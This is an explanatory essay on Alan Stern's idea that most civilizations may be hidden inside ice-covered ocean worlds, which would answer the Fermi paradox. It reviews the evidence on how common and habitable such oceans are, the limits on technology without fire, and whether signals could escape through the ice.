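# Alan Stern's buried-ocean answer to the Fermi paradox

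## What Stern proposed and where the idea came from

The planetary scientist Alan Stern has proposed that most of the galaxy's life, and most of its civilizations, if it has any, may live in oceans buried under ice and rock. He offers this as one answer to the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the expectation that the galaxy holds many civilizations and the absence of any sign of them. The shell over a buried ocean would protect the life below and hide it from astronomers. It would also make it hard for the inhabitants to leave, or even to learn that anything existed beyond it. Stern works at the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) in Boulder, Colorado, and leads New Horizons, the NASA mission that flew past Pluto in July 2015.

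### Fermi's question

In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi was eating lunch with colleagues at the Los Alamos National Laboratory when the talk turned to aliens and a recent run of UFO reports. He asked, "Where is everybody?" Matthew Williams gives this account in Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" XIII*, though the wording of the question varies between accounts. SwRI's press release on Stern's work (2021) dates the question to the early 1960s, which cannot be right because Fermi died in 1954.

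The remark became a worked-out argument only a generation later. Physics Today's *Where are they?* credits the astrophysicist Michael Hart with the first detailed examination, in 1975, and in 1980 Frank Tipler published "Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist". What is now called the Hart–Tipler argument starts from a single spacefaring civilization that settles habitable planets near its home, from which settlers eventually send ships to the next planets out. In *Life Before Fermi* (2018), David Clements, an astrophysicist at Imperial College London, gives the usual figure of 50 to 100 million years as the time within which such a civilization could visit every star in the galaxy, even at speeds well below that of light. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so the frontier would need to advance at an average of only 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the speed of light, including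 stops.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Where Is Everybody in Our Universe?* (2024) gives a shorter crossing time, about 30 million years. Even the slowest of these crossings takes only about one percent of the galaxy's history of around 10 billion years, so somebody should have arrived long ago. Hart concluded, in Quanta Magazine's paraphrase (2019), that the only plausible reason nobody has visited is that nobody is out there.

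Because one expanding civilization is enough to fill the galaxy, any rival answer has to hold for all civilizations, or very nearly all. It also has to explain both why nobody has come here and why astronomers have found no technosignatures (observable signs of technology, such as radio signals). The missing signals are the weaker evidence, because searches still have a short range. Clements notes that the Square Kilometre Array, a very large radio observatory, should be able to pick up air traffic control radar out to 10 parsecs, or about 33 light-years, which is a very short distance compared with the size of the galaxy.

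Stern's answer depends mainly on where aliens live, while most of the well-known answers depend on guesses about how they behave. Quanta Magazine lists several of these: technological species destroy themselves quickly, they came long ago and left, or they keep away from us on purpose.

### Two kinds of ocean world

Stern sorts worlds with liquid water by where the water lies. An interior water ocean world, or IWOW, is a moon or planet whose liquid water lies under a shell of ice, or of ice and rock. According to SwRI, the shell is typically several to many tens of kilometres thick. Jupiter's moon Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus are the standard examples. An external water ocean world, or EWOW, has its ocean on the surface. Earth is the only one in our solar system.

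The two kinds of world get their warmth differently. An EWOW has to orbit within its star's habitable zone, the range of distances at which a planet's surface can hold liquid water, but an IWOW can lie far outside it. According to EarthSky's *Subsurface oceans on alien worlds better for life than Earth's oceans?* (2021), a giant planet's gravity flexes and heats its moons, and radioactive decay may add more heat, so water can stay liquid beneath a frozen surface.

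News coverage has sometimes confused buried oceans with surface oceans. Hamill (2017), a newspaper story about Stern's idea, cited a prediction by Fergus Simpson of the University of Barcelona that most habitable planets have water over more than 90 percent of their surface. Those planets are EWOWs. They don't support Stern's argument, because anything living in their oceans could come to the surface and see the stars.

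### From Provo to the 2021 abstract

Stern presented the idea on 19 October 2017 in Provo, Utah, where the planetary science division of the American Astronomical Society was holding its yearly conference. He called the talk "An Answer to Fermi's Paradox in the Prevalence of Ocean Worlds?" *Where are the extraterrestrials?* (Talcott, 2017) reported it the next day. Hamill quotes Stern as writing that "the great majority of worlds with biology and civilisations are water ocean worlds", and that such worlds, under a thick covering, "do not easily reveal themselves".

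Stern may have given the talk again within a month. Williams writes in Universe Today that Stern gave a presentation of the same title at the Habitable Worlds 2017 workshop, which NASA's *Habitable Worlds 2017* (2017) places in Laramie, Wyoming, on 13–17 November. But Williams's list of sources cites the abstract from the Provo meeting, so Williams may have confused the two events.

In the week after Provo, Stern told Michael Wall of Space.com that he had submitted the idea to the journal *Astrobiology* (Wall, 2017, *Where Are All the Intelligent Aliens?*). It is unclear whether the journal published it. By January 2018 the idea had reached the radio programme StarDate, where Benningfield (2018), in the script *Water Worlds IV*, told listeners that many aliens might not know the rest of the universe exists.

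In March 2021, Stern made a broader case for the habitability of these worlds in a one-page abstract for the 52nd Lunar and Planetary Science Conference, "Some Implications for Both Life and Civilizations Regarding Interior Water Ocean Worlds". According to Gizmodo, he argued that an IWOW does not need a particular type of star, a particular distance from it, or a host planet on a near-circular orbit. It does not even need a star, because a moon orbiting a rogue planet, which is not bound to any star, could also keep its ocean.

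Stern had become more careful about civilizations since 2017, when he put the great majority of them in ocean worlds and described those worlds as naturally cut off. In the conclusion that EarthSky quotes, IWOWs "may contain life more frequently" than worlds like Earth, and intelligent species inside them would be "less likely" to become aware of the universe, travel in space or communicate. The later wording is easier to defend but explains less, because it allows for some species that do communicate.

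### The argument in steps

Stern has spread the argument over a talk, an interview and a page of text. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Buried oceans are common. Talcott reported the count in 2017 as at least four known IWOWs in our solar system and perhaps five or more others, against one EWOW. Stern sees no reason for other planetary systems to differ.
2. A buried ocean shelters life. Stern told Wall that impacts, stellar flares, nearby supernovae, a poor orbit, a missing magnetic field and a poisonous atmosphere all cease to matter under the shell. Life there would have more time, on average, to evolve complexity and intelligence.
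3. Life arises in many of these oceans, and in some of them a technological intelligence arises, meaning a species that builds technology which could be detected from another star if nothing were in the way.
4. The shell is in the way. It blocks city lights and broadcasts alike, with the possible exception of very-low-frequency radio.
5. The inhabitants stay at home. They may not know that their world has a surface, let alone that there are stars above it. If they do know, they have little reason to go up to a place that would probably kill them, and they would have to carry heavy supplies of water to survive there or in space.
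6. Most civilizations therefore neither signal nor visit, and the sky is silent even though the galaxy is inhabited.

The support for these steps is uneven. The claim that buried oceans are common rests on measurements from only one planetary system. Gizmodo pointed out in 2021 that astronomers had confirmed more than 4,300 planets around other stars but no moons around any of those planets, so extending the claim from our system to the galaxy was pure extrapolation. There is no direct evidence that life and intelligence arise in such oceans, because nobody has yet found even a microbe in one.

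Concealment, which got the most attention in headlines, explains only the missing signals. A hidden civilization that could build starships would still have crossed the galaxy in 100 million years. To answer Hart and Tipler, Stern also needs his claim that the inhabitants stay home, and this part of his argument does depend partly on alien psychology. "It is unclear why they would explore", he wrote in the passage of the 2021 abstract that Gizmodo reprinted. That is a reasonable doubt about creatures who have never seen a sky, but it falls well short of showing that none of them would ever explore.

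SwRI reports that Stern stressed two big "ifs": that IWOWs are the predominant homes of life in the galaxy, and that intelligent life arises in them. He also told Wall that there is probably no single answer to the paradox and that his suggestion "adds another element to the conversation". On that reading, buried oceans would hide a large share of the expected civilizations, and something else would have to explain why we don't see the ones on worlds like Earth.

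In Universe Today's *Oh, the Irony. There are Likely Water Worlds Everywhere*, Andy Tomaswick attributes to Stern the further caveat that highly intelligent life is very unlikely on these worlds, mainly because fire can't be lit under water. If Stern does think so, he has largely given up the third step of his argument. But the remark doesn't appear in the SwRI release that Tomaswick was working from, or in the passages of the abstract that Gizmodo and EarthSky printed, so it is safer not to treat it as his view.

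### Earlier and parallel versions

The science journalist Lee Billings published much of this idea three years before the Provo talk, in a May 2014 essay for the magazine *Aeon* that argued for a mission to Europa. SelfAwarePatterns' *It's time to look for life in Europa's ocean* (2014) reproduces the key passage. Billings suggested that "ice-roofed worlds" might be the default home of biology in the universe, and that life inside one could survive a nearby supernova or the ejection of its whole world into interstellar space. He went further than Stern later would on the origin of such life, wondering whether it began inside large comets before the planets had finished forming. Most life, he wrote, would never see the sky and would have little hope of getting above the ice, which might be why the universe looks so desolate to us.

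In 2015, Billings explicitly linked the passage to Fermi in Scientific American's *Looking for Life In Our Soggy Solar System*. Astronomers using the Hubble Space Telescope had just announced strong evidence for an ocean inside Jupiter's moon Ganymede. Billings argued that plentiful buried water made the Fermi paradox easier to explain, because life could exist where we would not have seen it. Some people drew the opposite conclusion, reasoning that if water is everywhere and life still appears only on Earth, then life or intelligence must be rarer or shorter-lived than anyone hoped.

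Clements reached the same conclusion in 2018 by different reasoning, and his reference list includes neither Stern nor Billings. He started from the early appearance of life on Earth. Fossil mats of bacteria show that life existed 3.7 billion years ago, about 800 million years after the planet formed, and one published claim, which may be disputed, would push the date back to 4.28 billion. Life seems to have started here almost as soon as it could. Clements took its requirements to be liquid water and a source of energy, and looked for places in the solar system with both. Most are inside icy moons, which together hold far more water than Earth does. Most of the solar system's life may therefore be there, and most of the galaxy's too if other giant planets have similar moons. Any intelligent life inside such moons would be sealed in and might be unable to conceive of a universe outside.

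Life's quick start on Earth is at least some reason to think that life begins easily. Stern's emphasis on safety doesn't address this, because a secure ocean helps life to last only once it has begun. Earth is a single case, though, and Clements notes in a footnote that complex life took much longer to appear there. Cells with a complex internal structure appeared about 2.7 billion years ago, and multicellular life about 600 million years ago. Perhaps simple life is common and complex life is rare, which would answer Fermi without buried oceans.

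Kevin Hand, an astrobiologist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, discussed similar ideas in his 2020 book *Alien Oceans*. *Could Strange Creatures Lurk Beneath the Icy Shells of Ocean Worlds?* (Ferreira and Kim, 2025) gives extracts in which he wonders whether a technological species with no night sky would ever feel the impulse to explore beyond its own world. He hopes that some such species have found a way to look through the ice.

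Stern was therefore not the first to connect buried oceans with the Fermi paradox. His additions to Billings's version were mostly about civilizations. Billings had written about life in general and its slim chances of getting out, while Stern asked what would happen to a technological society's lights and broadcasts, what its members could know, and how hard it would be for them to leave. He also compared IWOWs with EWOWs threat by threat, in a form that planetary scientists could check, and presented the comparison at their meetings. The point about the difficulty of hauling water into space seems to be his own, since it appears in neither Billings's passage nor Clements's paper.

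## How common and how habitable buried oceans are

Spacecraft can test two of Stern's claims, that buried oceans are common and that they shelter life. Both claims depend on heat, because a world far from its star would otherwise freeze solid.

### What keeps the water liquid

Radioactive heat alone may be enough to maintain an ocean in the largest moons, according to *The NASA Roadmap to Ocean Worlds* (Hendrix, Hurford and colleagues, 2019). Small moons depend on heat from tides. When a moon's orbit is elongated, its planet's pull strengthens and weakens on each orbit. This flexes the moon, and friction turns some of that motion into heat.

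Tidal heat is hard to predict. Saturn's moon Mimas has an elongated orbit but produces little heat, probably because its interior went cold soon after it formed. The Cassini spacecraft, which orbited Saturn from 2004 to 2017, measured about ten times as much heat from another moon, Enceladus, as models had predicted. Scientists still don't know whether that output is permanent or temporary.

Lingam and Loeb (2017), in *Subsurface Exolife*, worked out how thick the ice would be on a world without tides. In simplified form:

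H ≈ 7.6 km × (ln Λ / Γ) × (R / R⊕)^(2 − γ)

H is the thickness of the ice, Λ is the melting temperature of ice divided by the surface temperature, Γ compares the world's heat output per kilogram with Earth's, and R/R⊕ is its radius in Earth radii. The exponent γ is above 3, so larger worlds have thinner ice. If Earth were thrown out of the solar system, its surface would cool to about 35 kelvin, for which the formula gives 15 km of ice. Earth's oceans average only 3.7 km deep, so they would freeze to the bottom. A buried ocean needs plenty of water as well as heat. For Europa, the formula gives ice about four times as thick as more detailed models do, because it leaves out tidal heating.

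### Detecting an ocean through ice

Scientists infer Ganymede's ocean from magnetic evidence. Ganymede has its own magnetic field and faint ultraviolet aurorae. As Jupiter rotates, its much larger field sweeps over the moon and makes the aurorae rock back and forth. A salty ocean should reduce this rocking because salty water conducts electricity. Jupiter's changing field would drive currents through the ocean, and those currents would produce a second field that resists the change.

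Ganymede's aurorae should rock by about six degrees if the moon has no ocean, but the Hubble Space Telescope saw them rock by only two. Scientific American reported that this fits an ocean up to 100 km deep under perhaps 150 km of ice. These figures are rough because the effect also depends on how salty the water is.

Researchers also look for a moon's flexing, wobbles in its rotation, or water escaping from it. Enceladus provides the most direct evidence because it sprays water from its ocean into space.

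### The count in late 2026

Two years after Stern's talk in Provo, Hendrix and colleagues listed five confirmed ocean worlds beyond Earth: Europa, Ganymede, Callisto, Enceladus and Titan. Their candidates included Triton, Pluto, Ceres and Dione. The oceanographer Christopher German told Eos there are probably 20 candidates in all.

Titan's buried ocean is now in dispute. *Ocean worlds exploration*, a 2017 review, had named it as one of only three buried oceans supported by two independent spacecraft techniques. Radio tracking of Cassini had shown that Saturn's tides deform Titan two to three times as much as researchers had predicted, which an ice shell floating on water would explain.

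But a warm, soft interior with no ocean could flex just as much. Friction can distinguish the two cases. NASA JPL's *NASA Study Suggests Saturn's Moon Titan May Not Have Global Ocean* explains that a slushy interior would respond several hours late to Saturn's pull and lose a lot of energy as heat, while a liquid layer would reduce friction in the layers beneath it. *Titan's Strong Tidal Dissipation Precludes a Subsurface Ocean* (Petricca, Vance and colleagues, 2026) summarises their reanalysis of Cassini data, published in *Nature* in 2025, which detected this energy loss in Titan's gravity for the first time. The result agrees with a separate estimate from the moon's rotation. *Updated View on Titan's Habitability* (2026) puts the loss at three to four times the maximum expected for a moon with an ocean.

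Petricca and colleagues conclude that Titan has no global ocean. They propose instead a deep layer of ice near its melting point, with pockets of meltwater that could together hold as much liquid as Earth's oceans.

Friction that strong should have made Titan's orbit more circular, so their model needs some geologically recent event to have stretched it. *Origin of Hyperion and Saturn's Rings in A Two-Stage Saturnian System Instability* (2026) suggests that Titan could still have an ocean if much of the damping comes from friction between solid and fluid layers. That would explain the evidence from Titan's rotation, but it is less clear whether it would explain the gravity measurement. NASA's Dragonfly, a rotorcraft due to launch in 2028 and land in the mid-2030s, may help settle whether Titan has an ocean. It will try to detect icequakes, which an ocean would damp, according to Physics Today's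 *Data reanalysis throws existence of an ocean on Titan into question*.

Without Titan, the list still has four members, the minimum Stern gave in 2017. But Titan is large, rich in water and strongly heated by tides. If it has no ocean, size and heat are poor guides to which other worlds have one. Petricca and colleagues infer that ocean worlds may be less common than researchers thought. No other icy moon has gravity data as good as Titan's. That should change in the 2030s, when Europe's Juice and NASA's Europa Clipper, both already in flight, reach Jupiter.

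### How much of the water is liquid

Clements supports his case for life in icy moons with a table of how much water each body holds. The figures below are his, converted to multiples of Earth's water and listed with the state of the evidence for an ocean in each body.

| Body | Total water, ice included (Earth = 1) | Evidence for an ocean |
|---|---|---|
| Enceladus | 0.03 | Strong |
| Dione | 0.3 | Candidate |
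| Europa | 2 | Strong |
| Pluto | 3 | Candidate |
| Triton | 5 | Candidate |
| Callisto | 17 | Good |
| Titan | 20 | Disputed |
| Ganymede | 39 | Good |

Clements notes that much of this water is frozen. If Ganymede has an ocean 100 km deep under 150 km of ice, it has about five times as much liquid water as Earth, compared with 39 times when ice is included. Excluding ice lowers Titan's figure from 20 times to about one if the slush model is right. Europa has about twice Earth's water, and excluding ice lowers that figure much less because its shell is thin compared with its ocean.

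### A hundred worlds per star

Lingam and Loeb extrapolated from the solar system to the galaxy using the Copernican principle, the assumption that our situation is typical unless there is reason to think otherwise. They counted about 25 bodies beyond the Sun's habitable zone with radii between 500 km and Earth's. Then they added worlds that drift between the stars after being ejected from their systems. Simulations gave about 100 of these for each system with giant planets and 10 for each system without. Since only about a fifth of systems have giant planets, the average is around 30 ejected worlds per star.

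The total of 55 per star is several hundred times their figure of 0.1 for rocky planets in habitable zones. A second method gave a thousand or more drifting worlds per star, but it extrapolated from a single interstellar visitor about 100 metres across, 'Oumuamua, to bodies 3,000 km wide. Lingam, Balbi and Mahajan (2023), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Technological Intelligence in Land and Oceans*, adopted a later estimate of about 100 buried-ocean worlds per star and allowed for 1,000.

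These are counts of bodies big enough to have an ocean, as Lingam and Loeb say plainly. Of the 25 or so in our own system, only Europa, Ganymede and Callisto have good evidence of one, plus Titan if its ocean survives. (Enceladus is too small to make the cut.)

A stricter estimate leaves out the drifting worlds and counts only the four well-supported oceans, all of which are in moons of giant planets. If a fifth of stars have giant planets, and those systems resemble ours, the average is 0.8 buried oceans per star. That is eight times the number of rocky planets in habitable zones, some of which will be dry. Stern's claim that IWOWs outnumber worlds like Earth therefore looks sound, although the ratio could be nearer ten to one than a thousand to one.

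There is little evidence from other planetary systems. Clements wrote in 2018 that there were already signs of moons around some exoplanets and that the prospects for finding more were very good, but as of 2021 no exomoon had been confirmed. As indirect evidence, Lingam and colleagues note that many other stars have comets and belts of icy debris, which suggests that small icy bodies are common.

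### What the shell keeps out

Stern's argument that buried oceans are safe is strongest for radiation. Kilometres of ice block ultraviolet light and cosmic rays, and Lingam and Loeb expect a thick enough layer to protect an ocean from supernovae and gamma-ray bursts too. Life sealed off from the atmosphere isn't threatened if the air is poisonous or disappears. A planet in the habitable zone becomes uninhabitable before its star dies, but a world drifting without a star doesn't face this problem. Protection from impacts depends more on the thickness of the ice, and a shell several kilometres thick is a much weaker barrier than Ganymede's 150-kilometre shell.

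A small moon needs an elongated or tilted orbit to generate tidal heat, so Stern overstates the case when he says that "what orbit you're in" doesn't matter. Pluto and its moon Charon have settled into circular orbits and no longer generate tidal heat, and it is still not known how either could keep an ocean for long.

The ice that shields a buried ocean from radiation also limits the food available to life there, because it blocks the sunlight needed for photosynthesis, which feeds most life on Earth's surface.

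### Energy and nutrients

Life without sunlight has to get its energy from chemical reactions, so it needs a steady supply of substances that react with each other. One useful pair is oxygen and hydrogen, which forms where water meets rock. On Europa, oxygen forms at the surface, where radiation trapped in Jupiter's magnetic field splits water molecules in the ice. Stern lists this radiation as a danger, but it makes oxygen that life in the ocean could use. The oxygen first has to travel down with the ice until the ice melts into the ocean. This cycle takes 20 to 500 million years, according to *Europa's Oxygen and Aerobic Life* (Tolley, 2019), an essay on the website Centauri Dreams.

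Europa's oxygen supply is small. Tolley cites an estimate of between 0.1 and 100 kg per second for the whole moon. Lingam and Loeb's figure is close to the top of that range, and in their model it supports about 10 billion kg of new living matter a year, about one ten-thousandth of what Earth produces. That is roughly a third of a gram per square metre of Europa's surface per year, compared with about 200 grams on Earth. At the bottom of the range, Europa would produce a thousandth as much.

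A buried ocean may run out of hydrogen. The gas forms through serpentinization, a reaction between water and certain minerals that stops when the accessible rock is used up. Lingam and colleagues report that this may take only about 100 million years on Enceladus. That is about an eighth of the time between Earth's formation and its oldest well-established traces of life, so life in such an ocean might never start.

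On the largest moons, the water may not touch rock. Under enough pressure, water freezes into dense forms of ice that sink, and in Ganymede a layer of this ice probably lies between the ocean and the rocky core. Scientific American wrote in 2015 that this probably makes the ocean lifeless, but more recent models suggest that salts and nutrients can rise slowly through the dense ice. Still, Ganymede is among the less promising places to look for life despite having the most water of any moon, which weakens any argument based on the volume of water alone.

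Buried oceans might also lack phosphorus, which cells need for DNA and for handling energy. On Earth, rivers supply most of the ocean's phosphorus, but no rivers run under the ice. Lingam and Loeb calculated that if seafloor hot springs removed phosphorus at the rate they do on Earth, a buried ocean would lose all of it in about 29,000 years per kilometre of depth, or about 3 million years for an ocean 100 km deep. This now looks like the weakest of the objections. Later studies have found ways for phosphorus to reach Earth-like levels or higher, and in 2023 researchers reported phosphate in ice grains that Cassini had sampled from Enceladus's plume.

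Time is the more serious problem, because Stern's argument depends on buried oceans lasting. As a world's radioactive elements decay, its interior cools and its shell thickens, and the ocean may eventually freeze completely. Lingam and colleagues assume that a typical buried ocean stays habitable for about 1 billion years, against 10 billion for land on a planet in the habitable zone. If they are right, life under ice has less time to evolve than life on land, the opposite of what Stern argues. One billion years may be too short for large moons, since Ganymede and Callisto appear to have oceans today, 4.5 billion years after they formed. But it may well be reasonable for the smaller worlds that make up most of the count.

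### Microbes and large animals

Most of these limits would make microbial life sparser but wouldn't rule it out. In Lingam and Loeb's model, even a sparse biosphere could have around a billion cells per cubic metre of water, similar to some lakes under the Antarctic ice. Lingam said in *Life could be likelier on icy planets than rocky ones* (2017) that nothing definitely prevents life from evolving in such places, but most of it would probably be microbial.

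Large, active animals need far more energy, and nearly all of those on Earth get it by using oxygen, which yields about ten times as much energy from the same food as doing without it. Fish need around 4 milligrams of oxygen per litre of water, while sponges can live on much less. Tolley estimated that Europa's ocean would take between 3 million and 3 billion years to reach 10 milligrams per litre, about the level in cold seawater on Earth, if nothing used the oxygen up. With Clements's volume for Europa's ocean, it would take about three times as long, and the upper estimate would exceed the age of the solar system.

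Even an ocean rich in oxygen would not be enough to sustain animals, because they would use up the oxygen and only the yearly supply could replace it. Tolley estimates that Europa produces at most a thousandth as much oxygen per square metre as Earth, and possibly only a millionth. He concludes that any life there is probably bacteria that live without oxygen. The rule that animals need oxygen does have exceptions. Lingam and colleagues mention a tiny animal that lives without it, but that animal is a parasite of salmon.

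Grace Richards, an astrobiologist at Italy's National Institute of Astrophysics, told Ferreira and Kim that she expects any life found elsewhere in the solar system to be single-celled. Europa Clipper's radar can probe about 30 km into the ice, and its spectrometers will measure the chemistry of the surface, including any organic compounds that have come up from the ocean. NASA did not design the spacecraft to detect life, so it will not settle whether Richards is right.

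## Whether a civilization could arise under ice, be seen, or leave

Stern's answer requires more than microbes. Even if a buried ocean produced large, intelligent animals despite its limited energy and nutrients, they would still have to invent technology under water and in the dark.

### Technology without fire

The lack of fire is probably the most serious obstacle. Balbi and Frank (2023), in *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres*, argue that a species needs metals to build anything like a radio telescope, and that people first learned to work metals by burning wood and charcoal in air. Copper melts at 1,083°C and iron at 1,535°C. Open fires burn reliably only in air that is at least about 18 percent oxygen, which is more than complex life needs. Balbi and Frank therefore expect some worlds to have intelligent animals that use tools and communicate but never develop advanced technology.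 They give life in water as an example.

Volcanic heat might replace fire. Lingam and colleagues point out that some hot springs on Earth's seafloor exceed 400°C and that magma from underwater volcanoes starts out well above 1,000°C. The springs are hot enough to melt tin and lead but not copper. Fresh magma could melt copper but not iron, and a smith would have to work beside an eruption while the surrounding water carried the heat away. Balbi and Frank accept that geothermal heat could work in principle, but fire is available almost everywhere, keeps itself going and can be carried from place to place.

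Fuel can also burn without air if it is mixed with a substance that supplies the oxygen. Someone would first have to discover how to make such a mixture, and humans did so only after using ordinary fire for a very long time. Lingam and colleagues say that natural equivalents of fire might exist in some oceans, but that nobody has identified one.

Balbi and Frank call combustion indispensable, but their evidence is the history of one species. Humans' way of making metals wouldn't work under water. Their history can't rule out other ways, although nobody has yet described one in any detail.

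Water also makes movement harder. It is about 800 times denser than air, and drag increases in proportion to density:

F = ½ C A ρ v²

F is the drag force, C depends on the animal's shape, A is its cross-section, ρ is the density of the fluid and v is the animal's speed. At a given speed, an animal therefore uses about 800 times as much energy to overcome drag in water as in air. Lingam and colleagues suggest that this could keep aquatic animals within smaller ranges, and that animals with small ranges may have less use for intelligence. They call the evidence for a link between range and intelligence equivocal.

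The figure of 800 exaggerates the problem, because swimmers go more slowly. Lingam and colleagues cite a model in which the best speed for swimming is about a tenth of the best speed for running or flying. At that speed, a swimmer meets only about eight times as much drag as a runner or flier does. Water also supports a swimmer's weight, while runners and fliers spend energy holding themselves up. Whales migrate for thousands of kilometres, so drag does not seem to be a serious barrier to large ranges.

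Poor visibility may matter more. Even in pure water, an animal can see only about 80 metres, less than a thousandth of the distance in clear air. Some biologists think planning evolved after vertebrates moved onto land, where predators and prey could see each other from far enough away for planning to help. No sunlight reaches a buried ocean, so its inhabitants could see only by the light that living things make or by the faint glow of something hot.

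Animals in a buried ocean could rely on sound instead of sight, because sound travels much farther through water than light does. They could use it to sense their surroundings and communicate over long distances. Sound wouldn't show them the stars, but it weakens the claim that an animal in the dark could have no use for planning.

### Dolphins and octopuses

Earth's oceans contain clever animals, but none has built a civilization. Lineweaver (2007) notes in *Paleontological Tests* that dolphins and their close relatives evolved brains that were large for their bodies between about 60 and 20 million years ago, but haven't built a radio telescope in the roughly 20 million years since. Octopuses, whose ancestors separated from ours about 600 million years ago, don't seem close to building one either. Lineweaver adds that an underwater animal without hands might be unable to build one however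 large its brain, or might not be interested.

This is weaker evidence against underwater technology than it first appears. Lineweaver was arguing that evolution has no general tendency to produce human-like intelligence anywhere. He compared the human brain to the elephant's trunk, which also looks like the end of a long trend if one looks only at the elephant's ancestors. Only one of the many land species has built radio telescopes, and no marine species has, so there are too few cases to tell how much of the difference is due to water.

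Dolphins are also a poor model for life under ice. Clements notes that their ancestors lived on land and returned to the sea. Dolphins still breathe air, and a sealed ocean has none. Octopuses are a better comparison. They breathe water, and their arms can handle objects, so Lineweaver's remark about hands does not apply to them.

Marine animals have many of the abilities a technological species would need. Lingam and colleagues list recognizing themselves in mirrors, self-control, telling numbers apart, using tools and passing on culture, though these abilities are spread across several species. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) cites the discovery of tool use in crows and other animals as one reason to question how singular human intelligence is. However, Lingam and colleagues also cite a count in which perhaps 11 of 13 major improvements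 in animal and plant performance since the Ordovician period, which ended about 440 million years ago, appeared first or only on land.

Intelligence in a buried ocean therefore seems more plausible than industry. Gizmodo, in its report on Stern's 2021 abstract, called the rise of a radio-using species in complete darkness "exceptionally implausible" and thought the most one could hope for was a mind like a dolphin's or an octopus's. If that is right, there is no technology under the ice to detect.

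### What would show from outside

Stern has a much stronger case that we couldn't see a civilization under ice if one did arise. Astronomers can look for life on distant planets by searching their atmospheres for biosignatures, which are observable signs of life such as oxygen. This can work for an EWOW, where life exchanges gases with the air, but in an IWOW the gases stay in the water. Oxygen could even mislead astronomers, since radiation makes it on Europa's surface without life.

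City lights would not get far either. Water dims orange light by a factor of about 2.7 roughly every 10 metres. After one kilometre, about one part in 10⁴³ remains, and that light would still have to pass through the ice.

Stern's possible exception, very-low-frequency radio, makes sense because low frequencies penetrate salt water better than high ones. A radio wave drives currents in salt water and loses energy to them. The strength of the wave's electric field falls by a factor of e over a distance called the skin depth:

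δ = √(2 / (μ₀σω))

Here μ₀ is a constant, 4π × 10⁻⁷ in standard units, σ is the water's conductivity, and ω is 2π times the frequency. Seawater on Earth has a conductivity of about 4 siemens per metre. For a signal at 10 kHz, which is within the very-low-frequency band, the formula gives:

δ = √(2 / (4π × 10⁻⁷ × 4 × 2π × 10,000)) ≈ 2.5 metres

Such a signal can reach a submarine near the surface, but one kilometre of seawater is about 400 skin depths, and no transmitter could make up for that loss. Water with a tenth of the conductivity would help only a little, increasing the skin depth to 8 metres. A wave with a skin depth of 100 km, about the depth of the largest buried oceans, would take 44 hours to complete one cycle and could carry almost no information. Stern's exception therefore barely applies to a transmitter deep in the ocean.

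Radio passes through cold, pure ice far more easily than through seawater, because the ice conducts electricity poorly. In the models that *A Passive Probe for Subsurface Oceans and Liquid Water in Jupiter's Icy Moons* (2014) draws on, the power of a radio signal falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) over between 0.2 and 2.6 km of Europa's ice. The equivalent distance in seawater at 10 kHz is about 1.3 metres, which is half the distance over which field strength falls by the same factor.

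NASA is relying on this transparency to study Europa. Europa Clipper's radar works at 9 and 60 MHz, according to *Radar for Europa Assessment and Sounding*. NASA's *REASON* says it can reach depths of up to 30 km, but it may not detect the ocean. *Probing the icy shell structure of ocean worlds with gravity-topography admittance* (2021) cites an estimate that the radar could detect the ocean directly through up to 15 km of cold, still ice. Salt reduces a radar's reach. According to *A magnetotelluric instrument for probing the interiors of Europa and other worlds* (2021), a trace of chloride limits a radar on the surface to about 4 km in slowly churning ice, and pockets of brine would block the signal.

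Europa's shell is probably thicker than that. The Juno spacecraft measured microwaves from the ice during a 2022 flyby, and JPL's *NASA’s Juno Measures Thickness of Europa’s Ice Shell* (2026) gives an average thickness of 29 km for the region it observed. The uncertainty is about 10 km, according to *Europa’s ice thickness and subsurface structure characterized by the Juno microwave radiometer* (2026). The estimate covers only the cold, rigid outer layer, so the whole shell could be thicker.

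A signal from a civilization's transmitter frozen into the bottom of the ice shell would have to cross the ice only once, while Clipper's radar signal has to cross it twice. In the clearest ice, about one part in 70,000 of the transmitted signal's power would get through 29 km, but in the least transparent ice, the signal would disappear.

Even in the best case, where one part in 70,000 of an air traffic control radar's power escaped through the ice, the Square Kilometre Array could detect the radar from only about an eighth of a light-year away. Its range without the ice would be 33 light-years, and range shrinks with the square root of the power. The nearest star to the Sun is more than four light-years away. The inhabitants could deliberately send a much stronger signal or put a transmitter on the surface, but they would first have to know that there was someone to contact.

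Plumes provide another way through the shell, since a passing spacecraft can check the spray from Enceladus for cells or even pollution. Europa's plumes are less certain. Clements treated them as established in 2018, but SwRI (2026) reports that a new analysis of the Hubble data has reduced the discoverers' confidence in them from 99.9 percent to less than 90 percent. Roth, Retherford and colleagues (2026), in *Europa’s Lyman-α emissions*, found no evidence of localized water vapour there. Sampling a plume requires a spacecraft in the same planetary system, so it could reveal inhabitants of one of Saturn's moons but not a civilization around another star.

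### Learning that there is an outside

Stern expected the inhabitants to stay at home because they would not know about the surface, it would be dangerous, and water is heavy. But they might learn that the surface exists. A species that relied on sound could aim it upwards and listen for echoes from the top of the ice as well as the bottom. On Europa, it could also notice that the shell flexes every three and a half days, as the moon goes round Jupiter. Jupiter's magnetic field at Europa varies over about 11 hours, slowly enough for the changes to reach tens of kilometres into salt water, so a compass in the upper ocean would swing regularly in a way that nothing in the ocean could explain. These signs would not show the inhabitants the stars, but they would give a curious species good reason to suspect that something lay beyond the ice.

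The climb would be hard, though the pressure is manageable. The pressure under a layer of ice is its density times the strength of gravity times its thickness. For 20 km of ice on Europa, that is:

920 kg/m³ × 1.31 m/s² × 20,000 m ≈ 24 million pascals, or 24 MPa

The pressure at the top of Europa's ocean would be about the same as 2.4 km down in Earth's ocean. Juno's higher estimate of the ice thickness, 29 km, raises it to 35 MPa, still slightly less than the pressure at the average depth of Earth's seafloor. Creatures living there would be used to it. Unlike a human submersible, which keeps pressure out, their vehicle would have to hold pressure in as they rose towards the near-vacuum at the surface.

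Water would rise up a shaft through a 20 km ice shell and stop between 1.5 and 2 km below the surface, because ice is less dense than water. The greater problem is keeping the shaft open, since the ice near the top is at about −170°C. Melting a shaft one square metre in cross-section would take roughly 9 trillion joules, or the output of a one-megawatt heater for about 100 days. A real heater would need longer because much of its heat would leak into the surrounding ice. This would be a modest project for a civilization with power stations, but a large one if it had never had fire.

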